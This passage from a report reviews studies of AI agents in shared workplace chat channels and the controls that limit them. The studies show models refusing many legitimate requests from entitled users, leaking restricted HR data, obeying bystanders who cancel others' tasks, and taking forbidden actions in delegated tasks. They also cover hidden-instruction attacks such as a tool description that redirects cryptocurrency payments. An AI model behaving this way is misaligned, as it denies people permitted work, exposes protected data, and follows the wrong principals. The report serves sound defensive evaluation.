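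### Turning away people who may ask

In Siu and colleagues' tests, models refused 40% of improper requests when they had no information about authorization and 86% when they had both labels and permissions. But they completed only 61% to 63% of legitimate requests, regardless of how much of this information they had.

The researchers examined 500 of the failures on legitimate requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive ("HR data", for example), without considering whether this user was allowed to have it. In another 12%, the model claimed that an authorization was missing, though nothing from the runtime indicated this. Models that received permission lists as well as labels cited sensitivity less often but claimed missing authorization more often, because they misread the lists.

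Some of the failed runs reached the limit of five turns, and others stopped after the simulated file system returned an error, so the 37% failure rate is an upper bound on the rate of deliberate refusals. Excluding runs that hit the limit, models with full information completed 66.7% of legitimate requests.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1 refused at least 98% of improper requests but completed only 33–61% of legitimate ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of legitimate requests but refused only 32% of improper ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 64% of pairs right. An administrator who tested only for leaks would rate GPT-5.4 nearly perfect, but the team would find that it often failed to complete legitimate requests.

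*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in longer conversations. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, was first released in April 2026, and a later revision covers 26 models. In the access-control scenario, the model guards something like a salary database and is told who may see it. It has to answer a human resources director, for example, while keeping the contents from an engineer. Another model plays the users, some of whom lie about their authorization, apply pressure or pretend to be someone else.

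The privacy score measures how well the model avoids telling unauthorized people protected information, and the utility score measures how well it serves authorized people. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
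| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Newer models didn't always avoid the trade-off between preventing leaks and helping authorized people. Claude-Sonnet-5 leaked much less than Claude-Sonnet-4.5 but was less useful to authorized people, so the average of its two scores barely changed, from 87.4 to 87.6. GPT-5.6-Sol leaked as little as GPT-5.2 and was no more helpful. But GLM-5.3 did well on both, which shows that the trade-off can be avoided.

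These scores understate how much wrongful refusals matter in a channel, because most requests there are legitimate. Suppose people make 1,000 requests, 950 of them proper, and the model performs as the ten models did on average with labels and permissions. It would fail to complete about 352 of the proper requests and would carry out about 7 of the 50 improper ones. Everyday requests are easier than the benchmark's, which involve client files, finance or personnel records, so a real team would probably see far fewer than 352 failures. A leak can also do much more harm than a refusal. But a team whose model turns people away several times a day has a reason to ask for looser instructions, which would let more improper requests through.

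### How other people change the answer

A model may enforce a rule at the start of a conversation and break it later. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In a comparison of the first and last responses within the same conversations, Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and it had leaked something in 36% of the conversations by the end. GPT-5.2's score didn't fall, and Gemini-3-Pro's fell by less than one point. A Slack thread can continue for weeks, so for some models a single test question is weak evidence of how well they will keep following a rule.

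The researchers also reran the conversations with only one person speaking, to test whether the others affected the results. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5 for utility when an authorized person was alone with it, but only about 60 when unauthorized people were also making requests. Having others in the conversation seems to have made it more cautious with everyone. It leaked data in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an unauthorized person, but in none when authorized people were also present.

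Claude-Sonnet-4.5 showed the opposite pattern on privacy, scoring 89.6 when alone with the unauthorized person and 78.3 in a group. A company therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a channel by testing it in direct messages, or even know in advance whether a group will make it more or less careful.

Muses-Bench also gives each user a private session, so the model can give the human resources director the total salary bill without revealing it to the engineer. A model with perfect privacy and utility scores could still reveal the figure to the engineer in a Slack channel, where everyone can read the reply. Siu and colleagues don't test for this either, since they score whether the model takes an action, not who can see the result.

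### Agents that don't ask

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) gave agents a way to ask when they don't know whether someone is cleared to see a file, as a careful human assistant would. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated a company in which an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question about a colleague, a budget or a system. The assistant can see only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can open the full record, including fields the employee isn't allowed to see.

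The specialist also had a tool for sending a question back to the assistant, and the reply would have identified the employee and the fields that person could see. No specialist used the tool to check this access in any of the 90 episodes, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of them (78%).

Ten models each took part in nine episodes, and all of them leaked restricted information at least once. DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 397B and Mistral Large 3 leaked it in all nine episodes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.20 Reasoning and Kimi K2.6 in eight. GPT-5.6 Terra leaked it in six, GPT-5.5 in three and Llama 3.3 70B in one. Nine episodes per model are too few to rank the models.

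The setup made leaks likely. The specialist's instructions favored complete answers and described the assistant as a trusted peer, and nothing in the message identified the employee. The tool's description mentioned sending a question to the other agent but not checking permissions. The specialist might have used the tool more if it had been called "check what this person may see". The result shows that these models don't check permissions when nothing prompts them to, as in a channel with no written rules.

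In the human resources episodes, the specialists never revealed anyone's pay to the employee, but they revealed performance ratings in 21 of 30 episodes and whether someone was on a performance plan or watch list in 21 of 30, with some overlap. The employee wasn't allowed to see any of this information. The models may have protected pay only because it is commonly kept secret. This fits with Siu and colleagues' tests, where models withheld personnel data from people entitled to it. In both cases, the models seem to have reacted to how sensitive the information looked rather than to who was asking.

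Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the employee's verified permissions were sent with the question. In 20 new episodes with one model, the employee always got an answer and never received restricted information. The researchers counted any response with at least one relevant keyword as an answer, so some answers may have been poor. With only 20 episodes, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Even so, the drop from 78% is large, and it came from the information sent with the request, not from a better model.

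### Who may cancel a request

The channel rule avoids some of these problems by giving everyone in the channel the same access, so the model doesn't have to judge who may see the code. But it still has to judge whose instructions apply to a particular task. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to deploy a fix once the tests pass, and the designer then writes "leave it for now". Both are allowed to use the agent, but the designer might not have authority over the deployment.

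*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) tests this in a scripted company chat. In its example, Alice asks the agent to book a room called Maple once an agenda is final, and the agent promises to do it. Later, someone cancels. Under the paper's rule, only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the company's policy authorizes has "standing" to release the agent from the promise. A manager doesn't have standing automatically, and a junior colleague has it if Alice said so.

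The agent's instructions listed every team member with a title and manager, which is more information than the runtimes in the audit provide. Larger models still tended to obey whoever spoke. Without a written policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the task in 83% of runs after a colleague directly cancelled it and in every run after the manager did. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 89% and 97%. The models were more careful with hints. When a colleague only implied that nobody needed the room, gpt-6.1-sol checked with the requester 92% of the time.

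Smaller models often made the opposite mistake and did the task after the requester had canceled it. Their replies show that they registered the cancellation when it arrived but lost track of it a few messages later. The researchers also tested cases where the requester canceled and a bystander then told the agent to go ahead. The table shows the results with and without a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel.

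| Model | Acted after the requester canceled | Obeyed the bystander | Handled correctly overall |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% → 75% | 94% → 89% | 32% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% → 47% | 100% → 94% | 36% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% → 22% | 67% → 44% | 25% → 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% → 0% | 72% → 11% | 35% → 63% |
| gpt-6-luna | 8% → 36% | 72% → 44% | 29% → 49% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 50% → 81% |

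The policy helped every model overall, and gpt-6.1-sol the most, which is somewhat encouraging for an administrator who wants to write rules into a channel's instructions. But even gpt-6.1-sol mishandled about one case in five. Part of that came from losing track of tasks or misreading them, since it also failed to do 17% of the tasks that nobody had canceled. Most of those failures involved a request to post an announcement without the announcement's text being provided.

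The policy created a new problem for gpt-6-luna, which more often carried out tasks that the requester had canceled. This was fixed when the model also kept a written list of its promises and noted who had changed each one. With both the list and the policy, it handled 83% of cases correctly. Without the policy, the list made several models do worse, because they recorded anyone's cancellation as valid and then followed the record. The notes that Claude saves in a channel could cause a similar problem. In the discount code example, Claude saved Tom's remark about holiday codes, which made it a rule whether or not Tom had any say over discounts.

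A company may also want a different policy from the one the researchers scored as correct. In a small team, perhaps anyone who notices a deployment going wrong should be able to stop it without waiting for the person who requested it. That would also be reasonable, but the company would have to write it down, because the models don't consistently follow either policy by default.

### Older models and simulated companies

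The five studies provide different kinds of evidence, and none of them observed an ordinary company's channel.

| Study | Setting | Newest models tested | What the results can show |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Siu and colleagues | Paired scenarios with simulated tools | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Failure rates in both directions on the same requests |
| Yang and colleagues | Conversations with simulated users | GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude-Sonnet-5, GLM-5.3 | Effects of longer conversations and more people |
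| Ma and colleagues | Two agents in a simulated company | GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Whether agents ask before they disclose |
| Wei and colleagues | Scripted company chat | gpt-6.1-sol, gpt-6-luna | Whose instructions the agent follows |
| Shapira and colleagues | Live Discord servers | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | That failures happen with real tools and people |

The simulated studies can measure rates because the researchers decided in advance what the right answer was. In a real channel, it may be unclear whether the designer was supposed to see the sales figures, so nobody could score the agent's reply. The live study shows what persistent people can get an agent to do, but it has no count of ordinary requests to compare with the failures. The paired scenarios are the best evidence on whether models use authorization information, because only that information changes between the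 two halves of each pair. The researchers repeated the test with 45 pairs set in a hospital and found the same pattern.

None of the studies tested Claude Tag, and none tested Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest models available in December 2026. Those models could score much better. GLM-5.3 shows that a model can be both discreet and helpful in a simulated conversation, and gpt-6.1-sol resisted nearly all the bystanders. But the two newest GPT and Claude models in Muses-Bench improved on at most one kind of error, so a company shouldn't assume that a newer model has fixed both kinds.

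A company could test its own agent with the paired method. It would take real requests from the team, send each one to a test channel from two accounts, one that should get an answer and one that shouldn't, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. A few dozen pairs would be enough to show whether the model often refuses legitimate requests. But to be 95% confident that the agent carries out fewer than 1% of improper requests, the company would need to see it refuse about 300 in a row.

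## Which organizational controls have measured effects?

Besides choosing and testing a model, a company can restrict who may use the agent, make access expire, search its settings for mistakes, or have software block some of the agent's actions. These controls can affect four outcomes:

- Excess access, which is what people can get through the agent but not directly
- The time people keep access after they stop needing it
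- The number of wrongful actions the agent takes
- The amount of legitimate work that the control blocks

Any comparison has to include the last outcome, because turning the agent off would give a perfect result on the other three. Researchers measured some of the effects below in employees and others in agents doing simulated tasks, but none in a company's chat channel.

### Limiting who may ask

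Claude Tag has one switch that restricts who may use it in channels and direct messages. On the Team plan, the switch generally limits Claude to people with an account in the company's Claude organization. On the Enterprise plan, people also need a role that grants access to Claude in Slack.

The Enterprise switch can exclude fewer people than an administrator expects. According to Anthropic's documentation, every built-in role grants access, including the ordinary User role. To exclude a support lead, the administrator has to assign that person a custom role without access. Even this fails if the person is also in a group whose role includes access, because "any grant wins". If the retailer excludes its support group but lets its incident response group use Claude, a support lead in both groups can still ask about the payments code.

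People without access get a private notice if they tag Claude, but they can still read its answers to others. The switch therefore stops the support lead from asking Claude about the code, but not from reading an explanation an engineer asked for.

An administrator can also turn Claude off in every channel and then turn it on in a chosen few. If the retailer has 200 channels and enables 12, it has to keep only 12 member lists accurate for this purpose. One-to-one direct messages have a separate setting.

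Microsoft's April 2026 documentation describes a similar limit for Channel Agents in Teams. Administrators choose who can use the agent, and everyone else can only read its posts. The agent also won't use a file that the requester can't open. If the requester can open a file but others in the conversation can't, the agent lets the requester review the answer before deciding whether to share it. But Microsoft allows these agents by default and automatically adds one to each new channel that an eligible person creates.

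Neither company reports how much these limits reduce excess access or wrongful actions. A customer can measure part of the effect by counting the people who may ask the agent for something in each channel before and after the change. If 8 of the 32 people in #checkout lose that ability, they can no longer use the channel's access themselves, but they can still get a colleague to ask for them.

### Making access expire

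Under an expiry rule, people lose their channel membership after a fixed period unless they renew it. Suppose 5% of the members who need a channel stop needing it each month, as in the earlier model of membership drift. By the end of a 90-day period, or about three months, the share who no longer need access is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If only people who still need the channel renew, the share of members who no longer need it returns to zero at each renewal. It never rises much above 14%, compared with 46% after a year without expiry. If members' renewal dates are spread evenly through the period, the share stays at about 7%.

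This gain depends on who renews. If the software renews everyone automatically, or everyone clicks "renew" out of habit, nobody loses access and the share reaches 46% after a year, the same as with no expiry. The table shows the results when some people renew access they don't need.

| Unneeded memberships that people renew anyway | Share of members without a need, just before the renewal at the end of the first year |
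| :- | :- |
| None | 14% |
| A quarter | 19% |
| Half | 26% |
| 90% | 42% |
| All | 46% |

A rate near 90% is plausible if people treat renewals as they treat access reviews. Reviewers at the European company in Groll's research kept 94% of the permissions on their lists, although an unknown share of them were legitimate. A company could test its own renewals by checking how many people renewed after moving to another team.

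A shorter renewal period leaves fewer unneeded memberships but takes more work. With a 30-day period, the share of unneeded memberships would peak at 5%. But a company with 5,000 channel memberships would have about 60,000 renewals a year, up from about 20,000 with a 90-day period. Each missed renewal could also lock out someone who needs access.

The agent's own access can be temporary too. An administrator could attach the bundle with production logs when an incident starts and detach it when the incident ends. If incidents take up 10 hours a month, members could use the logs through Claude about 1.4% of the time. Someone has to remember to detach the bundle, and the answers Claude has already posted stay in the channel.

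These figures are calculated, not measured. They estimate how much a company could gain from expiry if people renewed carefully, but not how carefully people would renew.

### Removing access that nobody uses

A company can also look for unused permissions. If Claude hasn't queried the data warehouse from a channel in 90 days, an administrator could remove the warehouse key from that channel.

A rule that removes permissions after 90 days without use may remove ones that people need but rarely use. If a team uses a permission once a year on average, at random times, the chance of no use in a 90-day period is about 78%, so the rule would usually remove the permission before the team needed it again. For a permission the team uses once a month on average, the chance is about 5%. The rule is therefore safer for everyday permissions than for emergency ones, such as permission to roll back a deployment.

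The best evidence that companies could remove many permissions is still the review at the investment bank that Sinclair and colleagues visited. The reviewers judged what people needed, so the result doesn't show how well a rule that removes permissions based on use would perform.

Removing too much access can also lead administrators to grant too much later. Xu (2017) studied how administrators respond when a system wrongly denies someone access, and found that many security mistakes came from changing settings by trial and error to get around the denial. Xu argues that one basic cause is error messages with too little information about what went wrong. If a data warehouse returns only "permission denied", an administrator may give Claude a much stronger key than it needs. A message that identifies the missing permission would make it easier to grant only that permission.

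### Reviewing access when something changes

A company can review access when someone changes jobs or a channel changes, instead of waiting for the next quarterly review. Borah's checklist for the Cloud Security Alliance recommends reviews after changes to projects, membership or tasks, but includes no measurements of their effect.

Reviewing a person's access after each move can take far fewer decisions than reviewing the whole channel on a schedule. Suppose a team always has 20 people who need its channel, and each month one person moves on and a replacement joins. If the company reviewed the whole channel every quarter and removed everyone who no longer needed it, it would check about 23 names each time, or 92 a year. Reviewing access after each move would take 12 decisions a year, and people would lose their old access sooner.

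This works only if someone reports each move. If a quarter of the moves go unreported, three people a year will stay in the channel without needing access. After two years, the channel will have 26 members, and six of them (23%) won't need access. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues found that administrators don't always hear about such moves, so a company could also use expiry to catch the unreported ones.

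Changes to a channel are easier to catch than job changes because the chat software makes or records them itself. Claude Tag already responds to one such change without human review. Under the "Channel only" setting, if a guest joins while Claude is working in a thread, the next message from a workspace member restarts the conversation with less access, but the thread's earlier answers remain visible.

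For other changes, someone has to decide what access the channel should have. On the Enterprise plan, a company can name a member of the Slack channel as channel manager, who can change the repositories and credentials attached directly to the channel. This could put one person in charge who knows both why people are in the channel and what Claude can do there. But the manager can also add access, so the company needs to check those changes too.

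### Finding mistakes automatically

Software can look for access settings that seem wrong and ask a person to decide. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011), in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, an expanded version of a 2008 paper, tested this on office doors. In their example, a new student named Bob can open his office but not the lab that his office mates use, because nobody thought to give him access. The software works as follows:

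1. It lists which doors each person has opened.
2. It looks for patterns, such as people who open Bob's office usually opening the lab too.
3. It finds people who don't fit a pattern and asks someone in charge of the door whether to give them access.
4. It stops using patterns that lead to too many wrong suggestions.

The researchers had records of 10,911 attempts by 29 people to open 25 doors with their phones. They also asked the people in charge of the doors whom they would let in. In a simulation based on these records, the software found 58% of the access that the people in charge intended to give but hadn't set up. It also prevented 43% of the disruptive delays that users would have faced at the doors. Users didn't spend more time dealing with the system overall.

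This control reduces blocked work but doesn't reduce excess access. In Slack, it might suggest inviting an engineer to a channel their teammates use, but it wouldn't suggest removing anyone. To get suggestions for removals, a company would need software such as Baaz, from Das and colleagues.

*Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes P-DIFF, a tool that looks for changes in a system's access rules, such as an administrator granting more access than intended. The researchers tested it on data from five real systems, two of them from companies. It detected 86–100% of the rule changes, and on average 89% of its alerts were correct. It also correctly identified which change had allowed a particular access in 85–98% of cases.

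These are strong results for detection, but an administrator still has to decide whether each change was a mistake and then reverse it. P-DIFF could also miss the changes that matter most in a channel. When the product manager joins #checkout, the warehouse's rules stay the same and its log still shows Claude's account, so a tool that monitors only the warehouse can't detect the change. The company would have to compare Slack's membership records with the channel's bundles, which doesn't require inferring any rules.

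A company can also test the effect of a new setting. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes ACtests, a tool that does this for websites. It found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 packaged configurations. The packages' maintainers confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 44. Before attaching a bundle to every channel whose name starts with `inc-`, an administrator could run a simpler test by listing the matching channels and everyone who would gain access. The administrator would have to repeat the test after a channel was renamed.

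### Keeping strong credentials in private channels

Tenable and Anthropic advise companies to keep their most powerful credentials in private channels. Suppose the retailer has 2,000 employees and 32 of them are in #checkout. If the channel is public, any of the 2,000 can join and use the payments bundle. Making it private limits the bundle to those 32 until one of them invites someone else.

The company has to attach the bundle directly to the private channel. People can add Claude to a group direct message, where it uses whatever an administrator has attached to the workspace or to all of Slack. If an administrator attaches the strong warehouse key to the workspace, employees can use it in a group direct message without joining #checkout. Administrators can't turn Claude off or change its access for an individual group direct message.

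A private channel also hides the conversation from people who only want to follow it, such as a support lead tracking outages, so the team may need a second, public channel for news. The private channel limits who can join, but it doesn't remove members who no longer need access.

Tenable also recommends that companies let only named administrators add people to sensitive channels, route invitations through an approval process, and log them. The July post reports no tests of these controls. An approval process could stop careless invitations, but only if the approver knows what the agent can do in the channel and is willing to refuse.

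Companies can't apply the advice about private channels to Microsoft's Channel Agents, which didn't support private channels as of April. Those agents draw on the web and on the channel's own messages, files and meetings, so they hold no database keys that need protecting. But they can give a meeting summary to channel members who couldn't access the transcript.

### Checking the agent's actions

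The best measurements come from runtime checks, which three research teams tested in 2026, each against a different problem.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts the programs that connect an agent to its tools. Each program comes with a list of the access it needs, such as reading certain files or contacting one website. AgentBound runs the program in an isolated environment that blocks everything else. In one test, a program for Google Maps secretly tried to contact an attacker's server, and AgentBound blocked the connection because only Google's address was on the list.

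AgentBound blocked nine attacks in tests with malicious or vulnerable programs. Startup was slower, but after that it added at most 0.6 milliseconds to an average operation. It couldn't stop attacks that used only permitted access. In one, a program's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments to another account. The payment service was permitted, so the payment could go through. AgentBound also wouldn't stop Claude from reading the payments code for a product manager, because Claude is permitted to read it.

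The researchers also had a model write the lists of permissions. They sent lists for 96 programs to the developers, most of whom didn't reply. Of the roughly 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the list as it was. Separately, the researchers wrote their own lists for 48 programs, and the model's list matched theirs exactly for 28. Most of the differences were permissions the model had left out. AgentBound would block legitimate work that needed one of those permissions until someone corrected the list.

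*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that addresses hidden instructions with mandatory access control, which enforces rules that an agent can't override. Someone first labels each source of information by how far to trust it and each tool by how much harm it could do. SEAgent then tracks what the agent has read. If untrusted information leads the agent to use a sensitive tool, SEAgent blocks the action and warns the user.

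In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with hidden attacks, the attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In the tasks that used Slack, they succeeded against the unprotected agent 84% of the time. SEAgent also stopped every attack in a second benchmark.

SEAgent raised two false alarms on 214 ordinary tasks. Both were on tasks with three or more tools, where the false alarm rate was 5%. In each case, the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labeled "untrusted", before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, but SEAgent might then miss an instruction hidden in an article. SEAgent could raise many more false alarms in a chat channel, because a team's normal work often involves reading a customer's ticket and then changing the code.

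The experiments also did not test the case closest to a shared channel, in which one person tries to use another's permissions. Ji and colleagues consider this case solved because SEAgent keeps each user's information separate, but people in a Slack thread share that information on purpose.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MASDRIFT*, study agents that pass work to other agents. In one of their 600 tasks, a user asks for a batch of vendor payments but forbids paying any of them without approval. The restriction can get lost when a lead agent restates the task to the agents it assigns parts of the work. Agents working alone took forbidden actions in at most 1% of tasks. The average was 11.7% with a supervising agent and 19.8% with three levels of supervision.

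The researchers compared two checks. In one, software checks each action against the user's original request. In the other, each agent passes a list of permissions to the next and may shorten the list but not extend it. The second check stopped nearly all forbidden actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required, because agents removed permissions later agents needed. Task completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

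Comparing actions with the original request reduced task completion by only 1.6 points on average. The software allowed some actions, blocked others, and asked for confirmation when it was unsure or when the user had reserved the decision. The table shows how often agents took forbidden actions if the user approved every confirmation request, and how often if the user refused them all.

| Model | No check | User approves everything | User refuses everything |
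| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the remaining forbidden actions happened because the simulated user approved them. Refusing everything lowered completion by at most 1.1 further points for five of the six setups, but by 5.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real users would fall somewhere between the two extremes. Most people approved the dangerous command in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, so a company shouldn't count on getting the results in the last column.

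None of these three checks tests whether the person asking has permission. If the product manager asks about the payments code, reading that code is what the original request calls for. The closest evidence is still the small experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which leaks stopped once each question came with the employee's verified permissions. Even a perfect check of this kind would not prevent the wrongful refusals that Siu and colleagues found.

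A company would probably need to combine several checks. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) divides the problem into five parts: what authority a task has, what the agent plans to do, what it delegates, where information goes, and what has already happened. None of the 55 recent systems it reviews covers all five. In one example, a task calls for a single purchase, but two agents each have permission to buy. Each purchase passes its own check, so the company makes two purchases.

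### The controls ranked by evidence

The ranking reflects how strong the evidence is that a control has an effect, not how much a company would benefit from it. "Recommended, unmeasured" means the people who recommend the control give no measurement of its effect.

| Control | Tested on | Effect | Cost | Strength of evidence |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Compare actions with the original request | Agents in 600 simulated tasks | Fewer forbidden actions in all six setups | 1.6 points of task completion | Strong in simulation |
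| Block sensitive tools after untrusted input | Agents in two sets of simulated attacks | Successful attacks fell from 39% to 0% in one set | False alarms in 0–5% of tasks | Strong in simulation, if the labels are right |
| Detect changed access rules | Data from five real systems | Found 86–100% of changes | 11% of alerts were wrong | Strong for detection, not for removal |
| Isolate the agent's tools | Malicious and vulnerable programs | Blocked nine attacks | 0.6 milliseconds or less per operation | Moderate, from few attacks |
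| Suggest missing access | Records of 29 people and 25 doors | Avoided 43% of costly delays | No extra time for users overall | Moderate, but doesn't reduce excess access |
| Send the requester's permissions with the question | One model in 20 simulated episodes | Leaks fell from 78% to 0% | Some answers may have been poor | Limited, but close to the problem in channels |
| Remove unneeded permissions in a review | Employees at one bank | Cut most people's permissions by 30–50% | Some people lost access they needed | Limited, and not a test of removal based on use |
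| Make membership expire after 90 days | Calculation only | Peak share without a need falls from 46% to 14% in a year | About four renewals per member each year | No measurement, and no gain if renewal is automatic |
| Limit who may use the agent | Not tested | Fewer people can ask | Excluded people need a colleague's help | Recommended, unmeasured (Tenable) |
| Keep strong credentials in private channels | Not tested | Fewer people can join and ask | Others can't follow the conversation | Recommended, unmeasured (Anthropic, Tenable) |
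| Review access after a change | Not tested | Earlier removal if someone reports the change | One decision per change | Recommended, unmeasured (Borah for the Cloud Security Alliance) |
| Require approval for channel invitations | Not tested | Fewer careless invitations if approvers refuse them | Newcomers wait | Recommended, unmeasured (Tenable) |
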